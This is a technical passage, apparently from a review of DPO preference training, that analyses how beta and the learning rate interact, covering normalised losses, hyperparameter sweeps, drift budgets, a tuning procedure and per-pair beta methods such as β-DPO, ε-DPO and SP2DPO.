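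Those values are surprisingly high, given that a policy with no preference between the two responses would have a loss of 0.69. They are high because the log-probability gaps between whole responses are large, so a few badly misordered pairs dominate the average. Raising the gap on one pair from −50 to −10 lowers its loss by 40, but raising it from 10 to 50 lowers it by only 0.00005. The pair loss therefore mainly measures how wrong the policy is on the pairs it misorders, and changes little as the gap widens on pairs it already ranks correctly.

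Neither check covers responses outside the pairs, where much of the drift may occur.

### A loss without beta in front of the gradient

Kruzhilov's proposed remedy is to change the loss itself. Subtracting $\log2$ and dividing by beta gives the normalised loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\log2}{\beta}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

For a given beta, $\log 2$ is a constant and $1/\beta$ is a positive factor, so if one policy has a lower DPO loss than another, it also has a lower normalised loss. The two losses therefore have the same minimiser, where one exists. The derivative with respect to the margin is now

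$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which starts at −½ whatever beta is. Beta still determines how soon a pair saturates, but no longer multiplies the gradient.

As beta goes to zero, the squared term $\tfrac{\beta}{8}\Delta^2$ in the expansion of the normalised loss disappears, leaving the straight line $-\Delta/2$, which has a gradient but no minimum. In Kruzhilov's Adam runs, training was less stable at a beta of zero than at any positive beta, and he presents zero as a limiting case, not a recommended setting. A very large beta turns the loss into $\max(-\Delta,0)$, which penalises only pairs with a negative margin.

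Two policies with the same margin can have different normalised losses when their betas differ, so Kruzhilov's further claim that normalised losses are comparable across betas is too strong. A margin of 50, for example, gives −21.9 at a beta of 0.01 and −6.9 at 0.1, because the normalised loss can never fall below $-\log2/\beta$. The normalised loss does separate the two UltraFeedback runs, whose final held-out losses convert to −17.2 at a beta of 0.01 and −8.6 at 0.02. But it is better to compare runs by evaluating them all with the same beta, whatever beta each used in training.

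### Converting the learning rate, and testing the conversion

The gradient of the normalised loss is the ordinary gradient divided by beta. For SGD to take the same steps, the learning rate has to shrink by the same factor:

$$\text{learning rate}_{\text{norm}}=\beta\times\text{learning rate}_{\text{standard}}$$

A standard run at a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 is therefore equivalent to a normalised run at 0.00001. So is a run at a beta of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. The UltraFeedback pair thus shows what happens when a developer changes beta under the normalised loss and leaves the learning rate alone. In that case the flow equation for a single pair becomes

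$$u+e^u-1=c'\beta,\qquad c'=\text{learning rate}_{\text{norm}}\times g^2\,T$$

where $g$ is the length of the margin's gradient and $T$ the number of steps, as before. The margin now falls steadily as beta rises, with no peak in between. At very small betas it levels off at $c'/2$, because the run ends before the pair saturates. The normalised loss therefore restores the order that the constraint reading predicts, but it doesn't make the margin proportional to $1/\beta$ in a run of limited length.

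The conversion applies only to SGD. Adam already cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so a developer who switches to the normalised loss under Adam should leave the learning rate unchanged. Multiplying it by a beta of 0.01 would make the steps a hundred times smaller. The developer should divide any gradient-clipping limit by beta.

Kruzhilov tested the SGD equivalence on HelpSteer3 with eight pairs of runs at a beta of 0.01, each pair sharing a random seed. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.7% with standard DPO and 55.5% with the normalised loss. On the strictest IFEval measure, standard DPO scored 80.1% and the normalised loss 81.2%. None of the differences was statistically significant, although the smallest p-value was 0.08 and all four IFEval scores were higher with the normalised loss, by about a point. Kruzhilov acknowledges that eight pairs are too few to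 rule out a small systematic difference. But the steps are algebraically identical apart from rounding, so the experiment mainly checks the code. Kruzhilov does not claim that the normalised loss performs better than a well-tuned DPO run.

The same test on UltraFeedback also shows that gradient clipping can't explain the difference in drift between the paired runs there. If clipping had shortened the steps at the larger beta, the pairs would not have begun identically. The normalised runs had gradients 50 or 100 times as large, so a clipping limit that affected the standard runs would have slowed the normalised runs drastically. Instead, they reproduced both results, with length-corrected win rates of 49.4% and 63.4%, compared with 48.6% and 62.4% for the standard runs. Clipping might explain part of the unusually large ratio on HelpSteer3, where the initial gradient norms were probably about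 6 and 12. If both exceeded the clipping limit, the run with the smaller beta would have taken steps twice as long as the other run.

To compare two betas, a developer should sample from both final models on the same held-out prompts, at a temperature of 1 and with the same length limit. The developer should then report each model's drift per token and per response, along with its learning rate. About 2,000 responses are enough to measure a drift of 1 per response to within about 3%. For drifts near zero, the estimator of Amini and colleagues is safer than averaging log-ratios. During training, the unscaled margin and a pair loss computed with the same fixed beta for both runs can show which run is moving faster, but a developer should not choose beta by comparing DPO losses computed with different betas.

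## Choosing beta and the learning rate together

Under Adam, the learning rate limits how far a run can move the policy, and beta affects which pairs continue to influence the updates. The best value of one may therefore depend on the other. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much by varying both settings on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models. It reports benchmark scores, validation loss and how accurately each policy ranks its training pairs. It does not measure KL divergence, so the results show which settings produced good models but not how far those models moved from the reference model.

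### A joint sweep on eight models

Mahadik and colleagues trained every model at the same nine settings, combining learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then extended the Qwen3 grids where results looked promising. The 4B grid has 18 settings and reaches a beta of 0.08, and the 14B grid has 17 and goes down to a learning rate of 8e-8. None of these grids includes the common default beta of 0.1. Each run made one pass over about 259,000 pairs from the Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset, using AdamW, a batch size of 128 and a single random seed.

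Four of the eleven benchmarks use a language model to judge chat responses. The other seven are fixed tests of skills such as mathematics and common sense. Mahadik and colleagues put the scores on a common scale, averaged them, and expressed the result as regret, which is 0 for the best setting in a comparison and 1 for the worst.

On the 4B model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the better model would win about 85% of direct comparisons. DPO improved on the starting checkpoint by 176 points, but the worst settings left the model below that checkpoint.

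These settings did best at each size, with learning rates in millionths:

| Qwen3 model | Chat: learning rate | Chat: beta | Fixed tests: learning rate | Fixed tests: beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 4B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 8B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.02 |

The best learning rate for chat was 20 times lower for the three largest models than for the smallest. For the 8B and 14B models, the best learning rate on the fixed tests was ten times higher than the best one for chat. The trend is less regular in a curved surface fitted to the chat scores, where the best learning rate rises from 0.6B to 1.7B and then declines. Mahadik and colleagues present this as a description of five models, not a scaling law.

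The best beta was 0.01 in seven of the ten cases. Since 0.01 was the lowest value tested, the true optimum may well be lower. Several of the best learning rates are also at the edge of their grid.

Validation loss was a poor basis for choosing beta and the learning rate. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat evaluations, and on the 0.6B model it selected the worst setting. This is partly because losses at different betas are not comparable. But even when Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates within each beta, the rank correlation between low loss and overall benchmark performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model. Ranking accuracy on the training pairs, which doesn't depend on the scale of beta, agreed almost perfectly with the benchmarks on the two smallest models and hardly at all on the larger ones.

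### When a good setting fails to transfer

Developers often tune a small model and reuse the settings on a larger one. In this sweep, reusing settings worked from 0.6B to 1.7B (zero regret) but failed from 1.7B to 4B (regret of 0.997). The ranking of the nine shared settings on chat was similar between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but it tended to reverse between the two groups. Rankings were not reliably similar for models of similar size from different families either, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B and −0.40 between the two 8B models.

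At least one of the paper's individual regret figures is probably wrong. On the shared grid, the paper lists the same best setting for the 8B and 14B models, a learning rate of 1e-6 and a beta of 0.01. Using that setting on the 4B model should therefore give a single regret, but the paper reports 0.028 when the setting comes from the 8B model and 0.251 when it comes from the 14B model.

Mahadik and colleagues also repeated the nine shared runs on UltraFeedback. For the 8B and 14B models, the best setting moved from a learning rate of 1 millionth and a beta of 0.01 to 4 millionths and 0.04, the opposite corner of the grid. Each dataset's best setting was the worst on the other. They conclude that a setting from another model or dataset should be only the starting point for a new search.

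The length of the runs may explain part of this reversal. The UltraFeedback runs had about 470 steps and the Dolci runs about 2,030. At 8B and 14B, the learning rates of the best setting sum to 0.0009 over all steps on UltraFeedback and 0.0010 on Dolci. This sum roughly limits movement under Adam, so a run with a quarter of the steps may need about four times the learning rate. The similar sums don't explain the change in beta. Cleaner labels on UltraFeedback could, since they require a larger beta at the exact optimum, but the sweep didn't measure label noise. A fairer comparison of the datasets would use the same number of steps for both.

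### Best settings across tasks and losses

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller betas in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared DPO with seven other losses, trying at least six betas for each and, in most cases, four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. On the Llama models, they left out the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO because quality had already been falling as the learning rate went down. In one setup, they tried only one learning rate for SimPO.

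For DPO, they tried betas from 0.001 to 0.1 on the Llama and Mistral models, and up to 0.2 on the Qwen models. The best settings were:

| Model and task | Learning rate (millionths) | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summarising Reddit posts | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 1 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 1 | 0.003 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.5 | 0.1 |
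| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.3 | 0.05 |

For the same Llama 3B model, the best beta was five times larger on summarisation than on UltraFeedback. On general chat, all the best betas were at or below 0.01, a tenth of the usual default or less. On Llama 8B, DPO's best run had a length-corrected win rate of 26.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and its three best runs averaged 26.2%, so the exact choice may not matter much near the best value.

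Tuning also changed how the losses compared. Hu and colleagues had found IPO worse than DPO on a similar model, but in Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweep on Llama 8B, tuned IPO reached 28.2%, slightly above DPO. Its best beta was 0.001, which sets a target margin of 500. A run of fewer than 500 steps at a learning rate of one millionth is unlikely to bring a typical pair near that margin. At this setting, IPO probably works by giving every pair nearly the same weight throughout the run, much as DPO does at a very small beta.

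### Adding beta to losses without a reference

Two of the losses in the comparison, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no beta and use no reference policy. ORPO compares the odds of the two responses,

$$-\log\sigma\big(o(y_w)-o(y_l)\big),\qquad o(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a response. ASFT raises the odds of the preferred response and lowers those of the rejected one in two separate terms. Both methods normally add a supervised loss on the preferred response. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised training into a separate first stage and then multiplied every log-odds by beta, so that a beta of 1 leaves the preference loss unchanged.

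With beta tuned, ORPO's win rate on summarisation rose by 7 percentage points to 90%, and ASFT's rose by 43 points to 87%. On Llama 8B, the gains on AlpacaEval 2 were 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. The tuned versions had more attempts, because each baseline could vary only its learning rate. The extra attempts alone could produce a small gain, but not one of 43 points.

These gains are good evidence for reading beta as a scale. Neither loss compares the policy with a reference model, so beta cannot penalise drift from one, but it still sets how soon pairs saturate, as it does in DPO. A developer can therefore gain a lot from tuning beta even when there is no KL constraint.

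Gorbatovski and colleagues measured KL divergence from the reference and plotted it against quality. At high beta, the methods with a reference policy began near zero KL. ORPO and ASFT, which have no reference policy, did not, although beta still indirectly limited the size of their updates. So for DPO, a higher beta kept the model closer to the reference over this range, as the constraint reading implies.

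Two features of the measurement limit its use for setting a budget. The plots show each beta at whichever learning rate gave the best quality, so neighbouring points may differ in both beta and learning rate. Gorbatovski and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.9 from only the 40 most likely tokens at each position, so their KL can differ from drift measured at a temperature of 1.

### Whether the two settings trade off

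If quality depended only on how far the policy moves, the good combinations of beta and learning rate would form a ridge across the grid, with a change in one offsetting a change in the other. The direction of the ridge would depend on the optimiser. Under SGD with a very small beta, the margin grows with the product of beta and the learning rate, so a higher learning rate would go with a lower beta. Under Adam, a higher learning rate moves the policy further and a higher beta makes pairs saturate sooner, so a higher learning rate would go with a higher beta.

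Mahadik and colleagues report no such ridge, and some of their figures are evidence against one. On the 8B model trained on Dolci, the best shared setting was a learning rate of 1 millionth with a beta of 0.01. Raising only the learning rate to 4 millionths gave a regret of 0.29. Raising beta to 0.04 as well gave a regret of 1, the worst of the nine settings, although it should have restored quality if the problem was too much drift. This is weak evidence because each run used one seed, but it suggests that beta and the learning rate do more than adjust a single quantity.

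The best evidence for a ridge is a plot by Gorbatovski and colleagues of quality against the learning rate divided by beta. They found similar curves for the 3B and 8B Llama models, apart from small shifts. However, their DPO runs on these models varied beta by a factor of 100 and the learning rate only by a factor of 2. The ratio therefore changed mostly because beta did, and the similar curves don't prove that runs with the same ratio perform alike. The ratio at the best setting also differed by a factor of about 67 across their six DPO setups, so a developer can't take a good ratio from one task and apply it to another.

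### What tuning one setting at a time misses

Many studies have varied beta with everything else fixed, or tuned beta and the learning rate in turn. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) treated beta as the strength of a KL constraint and found that weakening the constraint improved DPO up to a point, after which quality fell. Dutulescu and colleagues found that DPO did best at a beta near 0.02, and Feng and Yang tuned one setting at a time on small models. These studies ranked runs by task performance, not measured drift.

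The earlier idealised Adam calculation for a pair with 75% agreement shows what such designs can miss. In this table, the first column of margins is for a run that would reach a margin of 20 if it took full steps throughout. The second is for the same run with ten times the learning rate.

| Beta | Margin at the lower learning rate | Margin at ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 |
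| 0.01 | 18 | 104 |

Suppose a developer starts at the lower learning rate with a beta of 0.1. Raising the learning rate tenfold hardly changes the margin, because the pair is already close to its optimum. Lowering beta tenfold slightly less than doubles the margin, because the run ends too early. Changing both together raises it to 104, but a developer who tried only the single changes might conclude that neither setting matters very much. Someone tuning one setting at a time would never try the combination if neither single change improved the score.

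A sweep over beta at a single learning rate measures beta's effect only at that rate, and the best beta may change with longer training. The sweep also can't show whether a better beta improved what the model learned or only changed how far it moved from the reference model, because a different learning rate might have produced the same movement at the old beta.

### Overoptimisation at different amounts of drift

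Early work on RLHF offered a way to compare such runs by plotting quality against KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models on the judgements of a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human annotators. As they optimised against the smaller models, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, an effect called overoptimisation.

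Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related losses. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, varying beta to produce different amounts of drift. They measured each model's KL divergence and its win rate as judged by GPT-4. Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, although DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. The decline often began before the model had finished one pass over the data.

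This is some of the strongest practical evidence for reading beta as a constraint. Larger betas reduced drift, as expected, and too much drift went with worse summaries. It also shows why the final checkpoint is a poor basis for choosing beta. Two runs may follow the same curve of quality against drift, with one stopping near the top and the other well past it. Fewer steps or a lower learning rate would then help the second run as much as a larger beta.

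A curve that shows quality falling as drift increases does not prove that drift causes the decline, because longer training and noisier updates can increase drift and damage quality at the same time. If two settings give different quality at the same drift, the KL divergence does not capture everything that affects quality. Plotting the full curves shows these differences.

### A drift budget from the number of comparisons

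In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the amount of preference data to derive how much drift a developer should allow. Their theory concerns policies that use comparisons to select better responses, and their experiments optimise against reward models. They did not study DPO training.

In their model, every possible response has an independent reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes a random share $p$ of all responses suitable. The policy learns about rewards from $M$ comparisons and may drift by at most $K$ from a base policy that knows nothing about them. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average reward can exceed that of the base policy by no more than

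$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Both limits follow from the number of suitable responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $N = 2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average, which limits the gain the data can support. Moving from an even choice among $N$ responses to a single one requires a drift of $\log N$. Once $K$ reaches that level, the policy can already pick the best of them, and further drift gains nothing. The recommended budget therefore grows with the logarithm of $pM$.

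If every response is suitable, $p$ is 1 and the logarithm is 11.7 for 60,000 comparisons and 13.2 for 259,000, roughly the sizes of UltraFeedback and Dolci. More than four times the data adds only 1.5 to the budget. If $p$ is 0.01, the figures fall to 7.1 and 8.6. The value of $p$ therefore matters more than the size of most datasets, but nobody can measure it directly from a real dataset. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylised measure of how far preference data carry over between prompts.

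The same dependence holds with noisy labels, although the guaranteed part of the gain then also depends on the noise. (The noise scale is $s$ here and beta in the paper.) To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labelled pairs. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons.

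For DPO, the budget is better used as a warning level than as a strict limit. Song and colleagues measured drifts of 45 and 69 per response in their summarisation runs, several times what the formula would give for a dataset of roughly that size. That doesn't prove that those models overoptimised, because the theory includes only the drift needed to select better responses, and real training also changes wording and length in ways that may have little to do with reward. The theory also assumes that rewards are independent, so it leaves out learning about responses that nobody compared, which is most of what a language model does with preference data.

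Converting the budget directly into a beta works even less well. If rewards under the reference follow a bell curve, the exact optimum has a drift of $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$. Setting this equal to $K$ gives

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{2K}}$$

With a budget of 11.7 and rewards that vary by about as much as the label noise, the formula gives a beta of 0.21. Four times as many comparisons would lower it by only about 5%. Yet the best betas in the sweeps by Gorbatovski and colleagues were between 0.003 and 0.1. The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and a run that stops far short of it can use a much smaller beta and stay within the budget. The developer therefore has to measure drift on the model's own samples and compare it with the budget.

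### A tuning procedure

The developer first sets a budget for drift per response, measured on prompts like those the model will receive. The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the budget should change as the dataset grows, but a pilot run is a better way to set its level. During the pilot, the developer saves a checkpoint after every tenth of the run, samples from each one, and plots quality against drift. A sensible first budget is the drift at which quality stops improving or an important skill starts to decline, whichever comes first.

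The next step is a grid search over beta and the learning rate. With AdamW, learning rates of 3e-7, 1e-6, 3e-6 and 1e-5 and betas of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 cover most of the best values in these sweeps. All sixteen runs should use the same number of steps, batch size and learning-rate schedule shape. If the best setting lies on an edge of the grid, the grid should be extended before that setting is treated as an optimum.

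Sixteen full runs take a lot of compute, but most of them can stop early. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. Stopping twelve of the sixteen runs at that point reduces the total compute to that of about 7.6 full runs. Early results are probably a better guide to the learning rate than to beta, because under Adam beta has little effect until pairs begin to saturate. It is therefore safer to drop whole learning rates first and keep at least two betas for each one that remains.

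The runs should then be compared at equal drift. Suppose the budget is 20 per response and two runs with the same learning rate give these results (the figures are invented):

| Beta | Final drift | Final win rate | Win rate at a drift of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 52% | 46% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 49% | 49% |

The run with a beta of 0.01 had the higher final win rate, but its drift was three times the budget of 20. At a drift of 20, the run at 0.03 was better. This comparison slightly favours the run at 0.03, because it had finished and its learning rate had decayed, whereas the run at 0.01 reached a drift of 20 partway through its schedule. If the result is close, the developer should repeat the run at 0.01 with fewer steps or a lower peak learning rate, so that it ends at the budget. If a run never reaches the budget, the developer can use its final result in the comparison.

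If runs with different combinations of beta and learning rate reach the same quality at the same drift, those combinations are interchangeable for that model and dataset, at least within the grid. The combination with the largest beta is the safer choice, since its drift should be less sensitive to a slightly wrong learning rate or a slightly longer run. If quality differs at the same drift, the amount of drift doesn't explain the better combination's advantage.

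The final choice should rest on more than one chat evaluation, with separate checks on skills that must not get worse. Where possible, the two or three best settings should be rerun with new seeds, because Mahadik and colleagues used only one seed and so could not estimate how much results vary between runs. They also found that two judge models ranked the settings similarly for models of 1.7 billion parameters and above but disagreed at 0.6 billion, so a very small model is a poor stand-in for a larger one. After a change of model, dataset or number of steps, the old setting can be the centre of a smaller grid, with drift measured again.

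## Setting beta separately for each pair or batch

A grid search finds one beta to use for every preference pair. Several research groups reject this approach and let beta vary between pairs or batches, but their rules conflict. One rule raises beta for pairs whose responses the policy already separates well, while another lowers it for the same kind of pair. Both reportedly produce better models than ordinary DPO.

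### Why pairs might need different values

On the scale reading, the reason to vary beta is that some pairs have noisier labels than others. Beta is lambda divided by the noise scale $s$, so a pair with twice the noise should have half the beta. With a single beta, the noisier pair's optimal margin is only half that of the cleaner pair, even if both have the same reward difference.

On the constraint reading, a developer may want to allow more drift on some prompts than on others. If the reference model handles everyday questions well and dangerous requests badly, the developer might want a large penalty on drift for everyday questions and a small one for dangerous requests. The theory allows this because the derivation of DPO treats each prompt separately, so each prompt can have its own lambda and still have an exact optimum.

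Beta can't vary as freely between responses to the same prompt. Suppose response A has 1 more unit of reward than B, B has 2 more than C, and the noise scale is fixed at one. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal margins are 10 for A over B and 20 for B over C, which sum to the optimal margin of 30 for A over C. If the developer raises beta to 0.2 for the last pair only, its optimal margin falls to 15, but the other two still sum to 30. No policy can satisfy all three, so training reaches a compromise that isn't optimal for these rewards under any single KL penalty. The conflict disappears only if annotators compared A with C at half the noise, because their log-odds would then be 6 and the optimal margin would be 30 again.

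### Adapting beta to each batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) began *β-DPO* with an experiment on data quality. They trained Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The "low gap" version kept the original pairs. The "high gap" version replaced each rejected response with one written by a fine-tuned Pythia model, which was usually much worse than the preferred response. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset.

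In figures that Fan and colleagues reproduce in their paper on ξ-DPO, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from about 42% to 33% with low-gap data, but raised it from 7% to 31% with high-gap data. A win rate of 7% suggests that training had badly damaged the model. A plausible explanation, on the constraint reading, is that pairs that are easy to separate keep pushing the policy for longer when beta is small.

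Wu and colleagues turned this result into a rule. For each pair, they compute $M_i=\beta_0\Delta_i$, the scaled margin at a baseline beta that is typically 0.1. The beta for a pair would then be

$$\beta_i=\big[1+\alpha(M_i-M_0)\big]\beta_0$$

where $M_0$ is a running average of $M$ over recent batches and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly beta responds. In the version they recommend, the batch average of $M$ replaces $M_i$, so every pair in the batch has the same beta. If the running average is 1, the batch average is 1.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, beta rises from 0.1 to 0.12.

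Averaging keeps the adjustment small. If $M$ has a standard deviation of 1 between pairs, its average over a random batch of 64 has a standard deviation of 0.125. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, beta would usually stay within about 6% of its baseline. Such small changes seem unlikely to matter much unless margins vary far more widely than this or the batches differ systematically.

The full method also filters the data. It keeps 80% of each batch, choosing pairs at random but favouring those with a scaled margin near the running average. Wu and colleagues tested the two parts separately, with these win rates on the original Anthropic data:

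| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| DPO with a varying beta | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| DPO with filtering, beta fixed at 0.1 | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Filtering accounts for most of the gain on the small model and about a third of it on the larger one.

Setting beta separately for each pair did worse than ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed beta. On a mixture with 10% high-gap pairs, the win rates were 49% with per-pair betas, 50% with a fixed beta and 58% with batch-level betas. At 40% high-gap pairs, they were 17%, 29% and 35%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers, and found that per-pair betas spread the margins more widely.

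The formula may be part of the problem, because it sets no lower limit on beta. With a running average of 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.6, a pair with a scaled margin of −1 gets a beta of −0.02. A negative beta reverses the gradient, so training would push this misordered pair further in the wrong direction. Averaging over a batch makes negative values very unlikely, but the per-pair version needs a positive minimum for beta.

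On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate from 40.4% to 43.4% and Mistral 7B's from 21.0% to 23.6%. Mistral's uncorrected win rate fell by about one percentage point.

### Testing a slightly different beta

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, propose ε-DPO, which tests for each pair whether a slightly different beta would separate the two responses better. Let $z$ be the policy's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses. At each step, the method estimates what $z$ would be at two neighbouring values, $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$, for a small $\varepsilon$. If $z$ grows steadily as beta falls, the method uses the lower value for that pair at that step. If $z$ grows steadily as beta rises, it uses the higher value. Otherwise, it keeps the current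 beta.

Training a separate model at each value would be far too expensive, so Lee and colleagues use a property of the exact optimum. In the exponential tilt, the log-ratio between policy and reference is proportional to $1/\beta$, apart from a constant for each prompt. Stretching or shrinking the policy's change from the reference therefore imitates a change in beta. They do this token by token with the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities:

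$$f_{\text{lower }\beta}=(1+\varepsilon)f_\theta-\varepsilon f_{\text{ref}},\qquad f_{\text{higher }\beta}=(1-\varepsilon)f_\theta+\varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$$

where $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the policy and the reference. Ordinary DPO computes both sets already, so the test needs no extra passes through either model. It does assume that the current policy is close to the optimum for the current beta, which is doubtful early in a run. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why larger values of $\varepsilon$ gave lower scores at the beginning of training.

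The meaning of the test becomes clearer when $\varepsilon$ is very small. Differentiating the log-probabilities under the first mixture gives

$$\frac{dz}{d\varepsilon}=\Delta-(K_w-K_l)$$

where $K_w$ is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, summed over the positions in the preferred response, and $K_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. Beta falls for a pair when this quantity is positive and rises when it is negative. With a margin of 10, a $K_w$ of 6 and a $K_l$ of 2, the result is 6, so the pair gets the lower beta. The test therefore depends mainly on the margin, with a correction for how much the policy has changed along each response.

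ε-DPO thus tends to lower beta for pairs that the policy already separates and to raise it for confusing ones. Lee and colleagues confirmed this on policies trained with DPO, where the pairs that would get a higher beta had smaller average margins, and they point out that β-DPO does the opposite. Although they introduce beta as the strength of a KL penalty, they explain the benefit through the gradient: a higher beta increases the training signal from confusing pairs.

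That signal changes beta very little at any one step. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, a baseline of 0.1 becomes 0.099 for some pairs and 0.101 for others. However, the batch average becomes the baseline for the next step, so the changes accumulate. If 60% of pairs lowered beta at every step and 40% raised it, the baseline would fall from 0.1 to about 0.04 over 480 steps. ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as a schedule that changes beta for all pairs together. Lee and colleagues found that a larger $\varepsilon$ made both KL divergence and performance rise faster, which fits this explanation. A further test could record the baseline during an ε-DPO run and apply the same schedule to every pair in a second run. Their main experiments don't include this comparison.

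ε-DPO's reported gains over DPO are large except on Arena-Hard with Mistral 7B, where the two methods were only about a point apart. With Llama 3 8B, ε-DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 46.4%, against 40.3% for DPO, and its Arena-Hard win rate was 36.7%, against 32.6%. With Mistral 7B, the AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 35.6% for ε-DPO and 26.8% for DPO.

Most of the baseline figures come from other groups' papers, which is a serious weakness. Lee and colleagues report a length-corrected win rate of 26.8% for DPO on Mistral 7B, while Wu and colleagues report 21.0%, although both groups followed the same published set-up. That difference is more than twice the gain Wu and colleagues report for β-DPO on this model.

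In a better-controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on the Anthropic data with starting betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and plotted win rate against KL divergence for each method. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. It also had a higher win rate than TR-DPO, a method that updates the reference policy during training, at a given KL divergence. These results are reasonable evidence that changing beta during a run can help, but they don't show that the changes have to differ between pairs.

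### Using a language model's judgement of each pair

Both methods take their signal from the policy in training, so beta depends on what the policy has already learned. SP2DPO fixes every beta before training starts. He and colleagues asked three language models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to judge 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. For each pair, a model rates how large the difference between the responses is, $m$, and how confident it is that the recorded preference is right, $c$, both from 0 to 1. Beta is then

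$$\beta_i=0.03+0.27\,m_i c_i$$

Each of the three models judges a pair under three differently worded prompts. For each model, the default method takes the median of $mc$ over the prompts and converts it to a beta. It then averages the three betas.

In one pair, a user asks where to find a turkey vulture to ride. The preferred response warns against it, while the rejected one suggests national parks. This pair gets a beta of 0.257. In another, a user asks for a picture of a dog, and both responses explain that the assistant can't show one and suggest an image search. That pair gets a beta of 0.059.

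Using lower betas for doubtful labels is consistent with interpreting beta as a scale, but the use of $m$ is harder to justify. Annotators agree more often when the responses clearly differ, even if their judgements are no less noisy, and multiplying $m$ by $c$ combines clarity and reliability in one number.

He and colleagues compared SP2DPO with DPO at the best of three fixed betas, and with a control that drew each pair's beta at random between 0.03 and 0.3. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

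| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 4.8% | 39.0% | 30.7% |
| Random beta per pair | 6.0% | 39.4% | 32.0% |
| DPO, best fixed beta | 7.5% | 41.1% | 34.8% |
| SP2DPO, default | 6.8% | 41.0% | 34.2% |
| SP2DPO, best version | 7.6% | 42.2% | 34.2% |

On all three models, the default version beat random betas by 0.8 to 2.2 points and fell slightly short of tuned DPO. The best version beat DPO on Qwen and Gemma, but He and colleagues used the same benchmark scores to choose it from at least nine combinations of judge and prompt. They tried DPO at only three betas, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues found their best betas for general chat at or below 0.01, so a wider search might well have improved the DPO baseline. On a fourth model, Mistral 7B, the best version scored 31.2% and DPO scored 32.6%.

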